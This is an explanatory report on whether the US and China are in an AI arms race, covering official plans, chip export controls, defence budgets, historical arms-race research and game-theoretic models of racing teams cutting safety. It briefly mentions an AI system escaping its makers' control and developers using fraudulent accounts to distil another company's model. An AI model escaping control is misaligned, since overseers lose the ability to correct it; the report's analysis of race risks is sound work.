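# The AI Arms Race: What the Evidence Says About AI Leadership and Relations Between States

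## The claim that states are in an AI arms race

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military strength unusually fast, each in response to the other. Since the mid-2010s, politicians, company executives and journalists have used the term for the contest to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), especially between the United States and China. Scholars disagree about whether the term fits, partly because people who use it tend to make three claims at once: that states compete over AI, that this competition is military and reciprocal, and that the winner will dominate the others for a long time. Strong evidence for one of these claims may do little to support the other two.

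### What the competition is about

Almost all current AI comes from machine learning. Developers show a program a very large number of examples instead of writing out rules for a task, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its output improves. Developers call those numbers parameters or weights, and the finished program a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, so a frontier model one year can be ordinary the next.

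Compute means the chips and processing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. For at least a decade, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, adding data and compute has steadily made models better. Compute is also the ingredient that governments can most easily get hold of. A customs officer can stop a crate of chips but not an idea, and very few factories can make the best chips. In 2021 Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, warned that a single plant made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips, and that only 110 miles of water separated it from China. (Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up.)

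Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers use the models over the internet, so the company or its government can cut a customer off. Others publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware, including a foreign army, can then run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take them back. How long a national lead lasts depends partly on which practice prevails.

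Two further terms describe systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House announced in September 2026 that the US and Chinese presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In US government statements since then, the phrase can mean any kind of AI.

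### Why governments want to lead

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, gave its reasons for developing AI in a 2017 plan, translated into English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The council expected AI to drive economic growth, improve medicine, education and care for an ageing population, help the authorities forecast unrest and keep society stable, and strengthen national defence. It also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, so much of the plan's discussion of leadership is about catching up.

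The American reasons overlap with these. Schmidt and Work put defence first, arguing that the United States could not protect itself against AI-enabled attacks without AI of its own. Their second reason was prosperity, and their third was political values, since they thought other governments might copy China's use of AI for surveillance. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan added technical standards. In the plan's opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, the administration predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits".

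Governments have another reason to compete in AI, which is to avoid depending on other states. A state whose companies and armed forces rely on foreign chips or models needs another state's permission to keep using them.

### A short chronology

- July 20, 2017: China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aims to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.
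- September 1, 2017: Russian president Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", in the wording of AP's *Putin* (2017).
- March 1, 2021: The US National Security Commission on AI submitted its final report, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).
- October 7, 2022: The US government announced export controls, rules that forbid or license sales to foreign buyers, on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).
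- November 19, 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme to acquire AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, as MeriTalk reported.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that many American politicians and investors took as a sign that China was catching up.
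- July 23, 2025: The White House released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", as Ford reported in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025).
- May 13–15, 2026: President Donald Trump paid a state visit to Beijing, on the dates that Fudan University (2026) gives, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results covered aircraft, farm goods and rare earths but not AI.
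- September 23–25, 2026: President Xi Jinping visited Washington, where the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

Most of these entries are plans, reports, a speech, or agreements to talk. Only the chip controls and the release of R1 directly changed what anyone could build or run, and neither was a weapon. The talks have not replaced the rivalry. After the September visit, ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed technology competition among the questions the two presidents had left unresolved.

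### Three claims in one phrase

The competition claim, that states try to outdo one another in AI, is the modest one. Their own documents provide most of the proof. China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" in 2017, and Schmidt and Work wrote in 2021 that "we must win the AI competition".

Those documents leave open whether the competitors want the same thing, since two states can compete hard while pursuing different goals. The State Council's milestones were largely about the industry's value and the use of AI: a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, with AI at work in factories, hospitals, farms, cities and the armed forces. The American commission of 2024 wanted AGI. The Chinese plan predates the language models that now dominate the field, so it cannot establish what Beijing wants today.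 But in late 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and speakers on Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* discussed the two countries' differing strategies and the reasons for them.

The stronger claim, that states are in a military arms race, is true only if they are building up military strength and each is doing so because the other is.

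Plenty of evidence points to a military purpose. Schmidt and Work feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort in future conflicts". *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) described their commission's work as part of a perceived struggle with rivals, presumably China and Russia, to turn advances in AI into weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the chip controls by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons of mass destruction, autonomous military systems and faster battlefield decisions. China's State Council wanted military and civilian researchers to share resources and put each other's results to use.

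Reciprocity is harder to establish. In 2017 China's State Council cited the AI strategies of "the world's major developed countries" as a reason for having its own. Schmidt and Work then cited China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade, and in 2022 a US Commerce Department official cited China's 2030 goal when she defended the chip controls. These examples show the two countries reacting to each other through plans and trade rules, but not that either army bought more because the other had.

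AI makes that last step especially hard to check. The same chips can train a customer-service program or a targeting system, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". They also find some behaviour that doesn't fit an arms race well. The US and China have not imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by allowing the American company Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was in an all-out military race would probably not let its rival buy the main input to AI. But it might if it thought sales would keep the rival dependent, so the loosening is evidence against the military claim but doesn't refute it.

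The dominance claim is that whoever wins the race will stay on top. The usual illustration is Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but speakers who repeat it usually leave out the rest. As Meyer reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017), Putin also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how if it took the lead.

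A lead in AI could become dominance in two ways. It could happen gradually, through market share, standards and profits, and the 2025 Action Plan seems to be mostly about this route. It could also happen suddenly, because AI systems already help to write the software for their successors. If better AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating (researchers call this an intelligence explosion), and a lead of some months could become enormous. Whoever held it would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues review worry, for example, that a state with this advantage could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding and destroying its missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by building a defence that no missile could get through.

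The same review also describes doubts. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. Other writers expect spies to steal the winner's secrets before the winner can use its advantage. Sceptics also note that even a brilliant weapon design has to go through procurement and production before it can sink a submarine. Rendall and colleagues add that no state would win if the first system escaped its makers' control, a possibility that the race metaphor leaves out.

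Schmidt and Work's letter includes both sides of the disagreement. They wrote that AI was "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", and a few paragraphs later that perhaps only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs. Both can be true, since invention may concentrate while use spreads. In that case, the main question is how much of the advantage comes from inventing the technology first and how much from using it well.

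None of the three claims implies the others. States can compete in AI as they do in the car industry, without arming. They can also arm against each other for decades without either gaining a permanent lead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. And a breakthrough at one company could, in principle, give its home state a decisive lead even if no other government had been racing.

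### Race framing and the security dilemma

Belief in dominance can still start an arms race. Race framing describes AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's version: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Officials who accept this framing will see second place as defeat and caution as something that could leave their state second.

They fear a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose one government builds large data centres because it is afraid of falling behind. Its rival cannot tell whether they will be used to run hospital software or plan missile strikes, so it assumes the worse and builds its own. The first government takes this as proof of hostile intent. Both end up less secure and much poorer, even though neither wanted to dominate the other.

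On this account, it hardly matters whether superintelligence would deliver world power, so long as enough officials think it might. Rendall and colleagues believe that China is not racing for it now but could feel compelled to start if the American race narrative spreads. They cite the AI policy scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. His conclusion is limited to that story, and China's government has also used the language of competition. In 2017 the State Council wrote of seizing the "strategic initiative" and building a "first-mover advantage". Technology companies profit from alarm about China, which is a reason to check their claims but does not make them wrong.

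In 2024, however, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely. He argued that a comfortable lead would give it time to make superintelligence safe and the strength to negotiate an international safety regime afterwards. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first, that it would then accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses, and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. Much depends on China's motives. American restraint and reassurance can ease the competition if China is mainly afraid, but restraint only helps China get ahead if it is set on dominance whatever the United States does.

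### Which evidence bears on which claim

The useful evidence on whether states are competing is official plans, spending, and measurements of who has the best models, the most compute and the widest use. These measurements can show that two countries are close or that one is gaining, but not why. Studies of speeches and news coverage show who describes AI as a race and when that description spreads, which is evidence about beliefs and persuasion, and only indirectly about what governments do.

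Past arms races provide a standard for judging the military claim, because they show what pace of buildup is unusually fast and how closely each side's purchases followed the other's. Field reports from wars show what AI already does in weapons and command posts. The best evidence on whether states are responding to each other is probably the foreign policy record, such as chip controls and the responses to them, because the date of each move is known. Surveys and simulation games can add some evidence about how people react to a rival's apparent lead, although players in a game face no real consequences.

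No one can observe the dominance claim directly, because no state has yet achieved such dominance. Formal models show which assumptions make a small lead decisive and when racers would neglect safety, but they cannot show that those assumptions hold. Economic and tax data bear on the gradual route to dominance because they indicate how much of the gain stays in the country where the AI companies are based and how much reaches countries that only use their products. The speed at which rivals copy or match a frontier model bears on both routes, because dominance has to last longer than the lead that produced it. Evidence on political stability is also relevant, because a state may be unable to use its lead abroad if AI has caused turmoil at home.

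## Comparison with past arms races

### What scholars count as an arms race

Whether states are in a military arms race over AI depends partly on which definition is used. In 1958 the American political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a peacetime competition in which two states or alliances keep adding to their armaments because their aims conflict or because they fear each other. He distinguished races that are mostly about quantity, in which each side builds more of the same weapon, from races about quality, in which each side tries to replace old weapons with better ones. He expected races in quantity to end in war more often, because their cost keeps rising, whereas a new type of weapon lets both sides start again almost level. If he was right, a contest over AI, which is largely about quality, should be less likely to end in war than a contest over numbers of tanks.

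The strategist Colin Gray set four conditions for an arms race in 1971. The rivals must know that they are antagonists, design their forces with each other in mind, compete in the numbers or quality of their soldiers and weapons, and increase or improve them quickly. Gray gave no figure for "quickly", which leaves a lot to judgement.

Later researchers wanted a definition they could test with data. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, reserved the term "arms race" for states of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Their military spending must also grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of the rivalry and not for domestic reasons. He treated growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation as normal. In an arms race, growth would exceed 10% and might reach 20 or 25%.

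The cause of the growth is the hardest part to establish. Nioutsikos, who studies Greece and Turkey, argues that a mutual build-up becomes an arms race because of the states' motives, and that researchers struggle to identify them.

Together the definitions give a checklist for the United States and China:

| Test | Does AI competition pass? |
|---|---|
| Rival states at peace with each other, aware of the rivalry | Yes |
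| Roughly comparable strength | Yes, at least roughly |
| Forces designed with the other side in mind | Yes for the armed forces in general, less clearly for AI |
| Fast improvement in quality (Gray) | Yes for AI models, less clearly for weapons that use them |
| Military spending growing by more than 10% a year on both sides (Wallace) | No |
| Rivalry, not domestic causes, behind the growth | Unclear |

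### What the two countries spend

Neither government publishes a reliable total for military AI spending. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021), the best-known case against the "arms race" label, relied on an outside estimate. It cited $5 billion for AI-related research and development in the 2020 US defence budget, or about 0.7% of the total. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, put the share at roughly 1% in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

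In April 2026, the Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, 42% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $53.6 billion of this was for autonomy, drone platforms and "contested logistics", meaning the supply of forces under attack. Most of the drone money would go through one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, an increase of 24,070%, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

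That percentage is misleading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" all unmanned efforts, including procurement, training and maintenance, so some of the increase is probably money that other offices used to spend. A drone budget also pays for airframes, motors and explosives, not just AI. Breaking Defense noted that only $1 billion of the group's money was in the base budget, so almost all of it depended on Congress approving additional funding.

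Figures for China are much less reliable. Beijing announced a defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $245 billion) for 2025, up 7.2% from 2024. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tries to include military items outside the official budget, estimated that China spent $314 billion in 2024. China publishes no total for military AI spending. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021, from a sample of army purchasing contracts, that this spending was more than $1.6 billion a year. That estimate is old, and the sample would not have included secret contracts.

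Private investment in AI is much larger than these AI budgets. Stanford University's AI Index put it at about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China in 2024. These figures exclude Chinese state investment. Scharre argues that adding private spending would only weaken the case for an "arms" race, since most of it does not go into weapons.

Scharre compares AI's share of the budget with a definition based on growth, but the share matters because Wallace's test concerns total military spending. If a state doubles an AI budget that makes up 0.7% of its defence spending, the total rises by only 0.7%. Doubling the whole $53.6 billion request would add only 3.6% to a budget of $1.5 trillion. AI spending alone is still too small to push either country over the 10% threshold.

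The total US defence budget could cross Wallace's threshold in 2027 if Congress approved anything close to the request. China's announced growth of 7.2% is below that threshold, though above what Wallace considered normal, and a build-up on one side is not an arms race under his definition. But a test based on total spending can miss a race in a single weapon. Historians recognise the Anglo-German race before 1914 by its battleships, and a comparable race in autonomous drones could be well under way before it showed up in total spending.

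The American drone request also shows how hard it is to establish motive. The autonomous warfare group absorbed an earlier programme, Replicator, which aimed to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. That suggests planners had China in mind. But the official who presented the budget, quoted by DefenseScoop, said that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", which sounds more like a lesson from current wars than a response to Chinese purchases. Planners could have had both motives.

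### Richardson's model of mutual reaction

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist, described this kind of mutual reaction with two equations. Let x be the armaments of one state and y those of its rival:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the speed at which a state's armaments grow or shrink. The term ky represents alarm. The more arms the rival has, the faster the first state arms, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax slows the buildup, because a larger arsenal costs more money and strains public patience more. The constant g represents grievance or ambition, which would lead the state to arm even if its rival had nothing. In the second equation, l, b and h play the same roles for the rival.

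Suppose that each state reacts mildly (k = l = 0.5), that costs weigh more heavily (a = b = 1), and that both have some grievance (g = h = 1). If both start with nothing, each arms at a rate of 1. When both reach 1, the rate is 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5. At 2 it is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the build-up stops, although the two states remain suspicious of each other. If they had started at 4 each, the rate would have been −1, and both would have disarmed until they reached 2.

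If the reaction rises to k = l = 1.2 and nothing else changes, the rate for equal arsenals becomes 0.2x + 1, which is positive at every level of armament. With time measured in years, two states that start from nothing have about 8.6 each after five years, 32 after ten and 268 after twenty. In general, the arsenals level off if the brakes outweigh the reactions (ab is greater than kl) and keep growing if kl is greater.

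Grievance also affects the outcome. If goodwill replaces it (g = h = −1) and the reactions stay strong, the result depends on the starting point. Two states will disarm completely if each begins below 5, but they will race if both begin above 5.

The model also shows why reciprocity is important to the arms race claim. If the first state reacts strongly (k = 1.2) but the rival ignores it (l = 0), then kl is zero, the rival stays at 1 and the first state stops at 2.2. Similarly, if the United States were alarmed and China were indifferent, there could be a large American build-up without a spiral.

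Richardson's equations fit European military spending before the First World War quite well, but they leave out decisions, negotiations and attacks. A good fit also doesn't prove that states armed out of alarm at each other, since two states may both be arming against a third.

It is not obvious how to measure each side's level of arms in an AI race. James Lewis points out in a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis that even when racers had battleships or missiles to count, the totals did not show who could use the weapons well. Military AI spending would be the closest equivalent, but the Chinese figure is a guess. Drones can be counted, but a software update can change how effective a drone is overnight.

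Compute is easier to measure, but companies buy most of it to make money. Unlike a battleship, a data centre may pay for itself, which changes the braking term in the equation. Compute can therefore keep growing quickly in both countries even if neither fears the other.

The capability of the best models would be a fourth candidate, but it makes Richardson's alarm term, ky, ambiguous. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and China's DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) attributes this speed partly to o1 having shown competitors that the approach worked. Such imitation also happens between ordinary commercial rivals, but in the data it looks just like alarm, because x rises after y does.

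### The case against the label

Besides his point about spending, Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Like electricity, such a technology is used across most of the economy and changes how it works. A state that adopts AI and modernises its army is not necessarily racing, even if it has a competitor in mind. Lewis goes further in his CEPA piece and describes the creation of AI tools as largely a business competition, in which dozens of companies pursue profit and the leading ones are not building weapons.

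The stakes can be high even if "arms race" is the wrong label. According to figures Scharre takes from the historian Paul Kennedy, Europe had about a quarter of world manufacturing in 1790 and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62% and China 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. Industrial technology, most of it civilian, had shifted military power more than most arms races did. This supports a version of the dominance claim, but the shift took a century and depended on adopting the technology widely rather than inventing it first.

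Other critics object to the word "race". Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, asked what states were racing toward, since machine learning is a set of methods with uses ranging from image recognition to composing music. Arbel and Tokson extend this objection to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which promised to win "just like we won the space race". They argue that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, and that a new capability gives its inventor an advantage only until others copy it. Politicians who promise victory don't usually say they intend to disable the competitor permanently through conquest, destruction or a threat of annihilation, which Arbel and Tokson argue is the only way to win for good.

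This is a good objection to the dominance claim, but it barely weakens the military one, because arms races never had finish lines. Britain and Germany could have kept building battleships indefinitely, and scholars who call their contest an arms race are not predicting a winner.

The objection also depends on how fast AI knowledge leaks. Arbel and Tokson list several channels, including published research, staff hired from rivals, espionage and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The US company Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades. Those leads rest on factories and on know-how that nobody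 has written down. AI also depends on advanced chips that require such factories and know-how, so rivals can't easily copy the chips even though AI methods spread easily.

The closest thing to a finish line in the AI race would be a system that improves itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen, because returns in technology usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would still limit progress. Past arms races offer little evidence of how long such a lead would last, because none involved a weapon that could design its own successor.

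### A security dilemma without an arms race

Scharre denies that there is an arms race, but the best reply to him is his own view, in the same article, that the United States and its rivals are in a security dilemma. A security dilemma requires no particular rate of spending, because states can make each other less safe by changing how weapons work while their budgets stay flat.

Scharre's main worry is speed. In 2016, while serving at the Pentagon, Robert Work asked what the United States would do if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made decisions faster than humans, "even if they're bad". An army facing such a rival might automate more of its own decisions to keep up, and the rival would then do the same. Neither would gain an advantage in speed, and both would have less control over how a war escalated or ended. Scharre compares this with automated trading, which has contributed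 to sudden market crashes, but no authority can pause a war the way regulators can halt a stock exchange for a few minutes.

He also fears that a rush to deploy AI would lead armies to skip tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem that later contributed to a crash that killed 19 people. The example shows that armed forces cut corners, but the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The next section covers formal models of whether rivalry has the same effect.

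One weakness of the security dilemma as an explanation is that almost any rivalry fits it. Without a threshold like Wallace's, it's hard to say what would count against it. The most convincing evidence would be a dated sequence in which one army gave its machines more authority and another then did the same, citing the first army's decision as its reason. Scharre offered no such sequence for AI in 2021 and described the competition in speed as a possibility. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, now regard arms race dynamics in military AI as "already observable". They cite the spread of battlefield-tested AI between states and the exchange of knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This is evidence of rapid diffusion and cooperation among allies, but only indirect evidence that two rivals are driving each other on.

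Arming is not always a mistake. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, the political scientist Charles Glaser asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself, given the threats it faces. If it is, restraint could leave the state worse off, even though arming provokes a response.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Researchers have argued for almost fifty years about whether arms races lead to war, and their estimates have changed a good deal. Wallace studied serious disputes between major powers. He calculated how fast each power's military spending was rising before the dispute, then multiplied the two rates, so the result was high only if both sides were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82%), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4%).

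Critics found this result suspiciously strong. Wallace had multiplied the two sides' rates of arming, which can give a high score even when one side is arming quickly and the other hardly at all. He had also split the two world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate success for his theory. Diehl (1983), in a reply also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, recoded the disputes from 1816 to 1970, and the relationship disappeared. Only 25% of disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77% of the wars did not follow one.

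In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Sample then applied the critics' own measures to several lists of disputes and found a significant link between arms races and war every time. In one test, 14 of 53 disputes after an arms race became wars (26%), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8%). She also found that many arms races earlier studies had counted as peaceful were between countries that fought each other within five years.

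All three studies began with disputes, so they could not detect an arms race that had frightened both sides into avoiding disputes. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) first identified arms races between long-standing rivals from 1816 to 1993, then looked at what followed. Their list, reproduced in peacesciencer's *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*, has 71 races. They found that these races made both disputes and wars more likely.

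So arms races and war are probably linked, but less strongly than Wallace found. In Sample's figures, disputes were roughly three times as likely to become wars if they followed an arms race, compared with twenty times in Wallace's. Even after an arms race, about three in four of the disputes in Sample's data did not become wars.

The link between arms races and war may also not be causal, since states that hate each other are likely both to arm and to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. The 1930s complicate the view that arms races cause wars. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* attributes the Second World War to the failure of France, Britain and the United States to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan.

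The most recent large study gives some support to deterrence. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, used data on 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher military spending did not make conflict more likely in the short run. A 12% increase in spending was associated with a 2% fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later, relative to the average. This conflicts with Gibler and colleagues less than it seems to, because most of the conflicts in the data were civil wars and most of the spending increases were ordinary ones that no rival matched. For direct conflict between two states, Benmelech and Monteiro found no significant effect in either direction.

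We cannot apply any of these percentages directly to AI, because they describe states whose total military spending or forces grew unusually fast together. The United States and China do not clearly fit that description. The percentages would become more relevant if the American budget grew as requested and China responded with a similar increase.

### The missile gap

Richardson's equations assume that each government knows what weapons the other has, but in the late 1950s the United States did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, American intelligence analysts projected that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. They based this projection on what they thought Soviet factories could produce, not on missiles that anyone had seen. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made matters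 worse by boasting about mass production, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Even that was too high, and the missile gap was in America's favour.

In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, yet the following month Kennedy still asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build land-based missiles. The American land-based force eventually levelled off at 1,054 missiles. The Soviet Union, which by then was behind, had passed that number by 1970. In Richardson's terms, the United States reacted to an imagined level of y, the Soviet arsenal, and the resulting increase in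 x, its own arsenal, gave the Soviet Union a real build-up to react to.

Errors can go the other way as well. The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949, came years before the CIA thought most likely.

Capacity is what outsiders can see of AI, so it is a tempting basis for estimates, as it was in 1957. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can estimate how many chips it holds. But unlike a launcher, a data centre can have many purposes.

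## Formal models of a race between rivals

In Richardson's equations, states react to each other automatically, while game theory treats them as players who choose, each knowing that the result also depends on what the other does. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as when both sides in a race neglect safety because either would fall behind if it alone were careful. Game theorists who study AI mostly ask when that would happen and whether rivals could avoid it.

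### How a close rival makes the leader careless

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model that several later papers extend. Teams, which can be states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

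A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It has two options:

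- **Stay behind.** The leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
- **Undercut the leader.** The follower wins, but its AI works with a probability of just under s − Δ, so that is its payoff.

The follower is indifferent when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = Δ/e. The follower would undercut a leader that took more precautions than that, and a leader that took fewer would run extra risk for no benefit. So the leader's safety is Δ/e, capped at 1.

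With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower gets 0.2 either way, by staying behind (0.4 × 0.5) or by undercutting (0.4 − 0.2). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by undercutting, so it would undercut. With the same lead, an enmity of 1 raises the chance of disaster to 80%. If enmity stays at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety.

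This is a formal version of Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable American lead would buy time for safety. But Armstrong and his co-authors take the lead as given, so their model doesn't cover what a rival might do while the lead is growing. The rivals in the model also can't stay out of the race or negotiate.

In the model, disaster is certain when the two teams are exactly level (Δ/e = 0), even if they barely dislike each other, which is hard to believe. This follows from the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, so level rivals can keep undercutting each other's precautions until they have none left.

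### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors also considered teams that know less. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
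|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), capability matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), capability matters little (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so the winner is risky only if both teams are weak, which is fairly unlikely when capability matters a lot. Teams that know both capabilities take risks when the two are close, which can happen at any level. In the second row, teams that know only their own capability are always weak enough to take risks, while teams that know both sometimes find a gap wide enough for the leader to be careful.

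Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, considered the assumption that the best performer always wins too strong. In their model of two states, performance is still capability minus safety, but the probability that state 1 wins is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performance, e is here the mathematical constant 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. If state 1's performance is 0.2 higher, it wins 55% of the time when m = 1 and 98% of the time when m = 20.

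In one formal model, races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead is more likely to settle the outcome. Openness about capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does, unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners, and the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. The race is also more dangerous if carelessness by the losing state, and not just the winner, can cause a disaster.

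Their historical example is the atomic bomb, which the United States rushed to build partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Better information about Soviet missiles would probably also have calmed American planners in the late 1950s. But if an intelligence explosion could turn a few weeks' lead in AI into dominance, knowing that the race was close might make the rivals more reckless.

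*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a race over time. In each period, a state can deploy a technology or wait until it understands it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits unless it catches up, so in these cases a closer race is more dangerous. But a capable and very hostile state that is slightly behind will gamble on an unsafe version because it has no other way to win, and the risk falls if it catches up. A bigger lead therefore isn't always safer, contrary to the model of Armstrong and his co-authors. If Beijing saw an American victory as a catastrophe, keeping China just behind could be more dangerous than letting it catch up.

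Stafford and his co-authors also found that safety research can backfire, because states may deploy a somewhat safer technology earlier or in a more powerful form, which can cancel the benefit. But past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the overall risk.

### Is racing a prisoner's dilemma?

These models are mostly about how carelessly states would race, while payoff tables cover the earlier decision of whether to race at all. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) began with the payoffs they think supporters of racing have in mind, then changed them in two steps. The numbers are one state's payoffs, and only their order matters.

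| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
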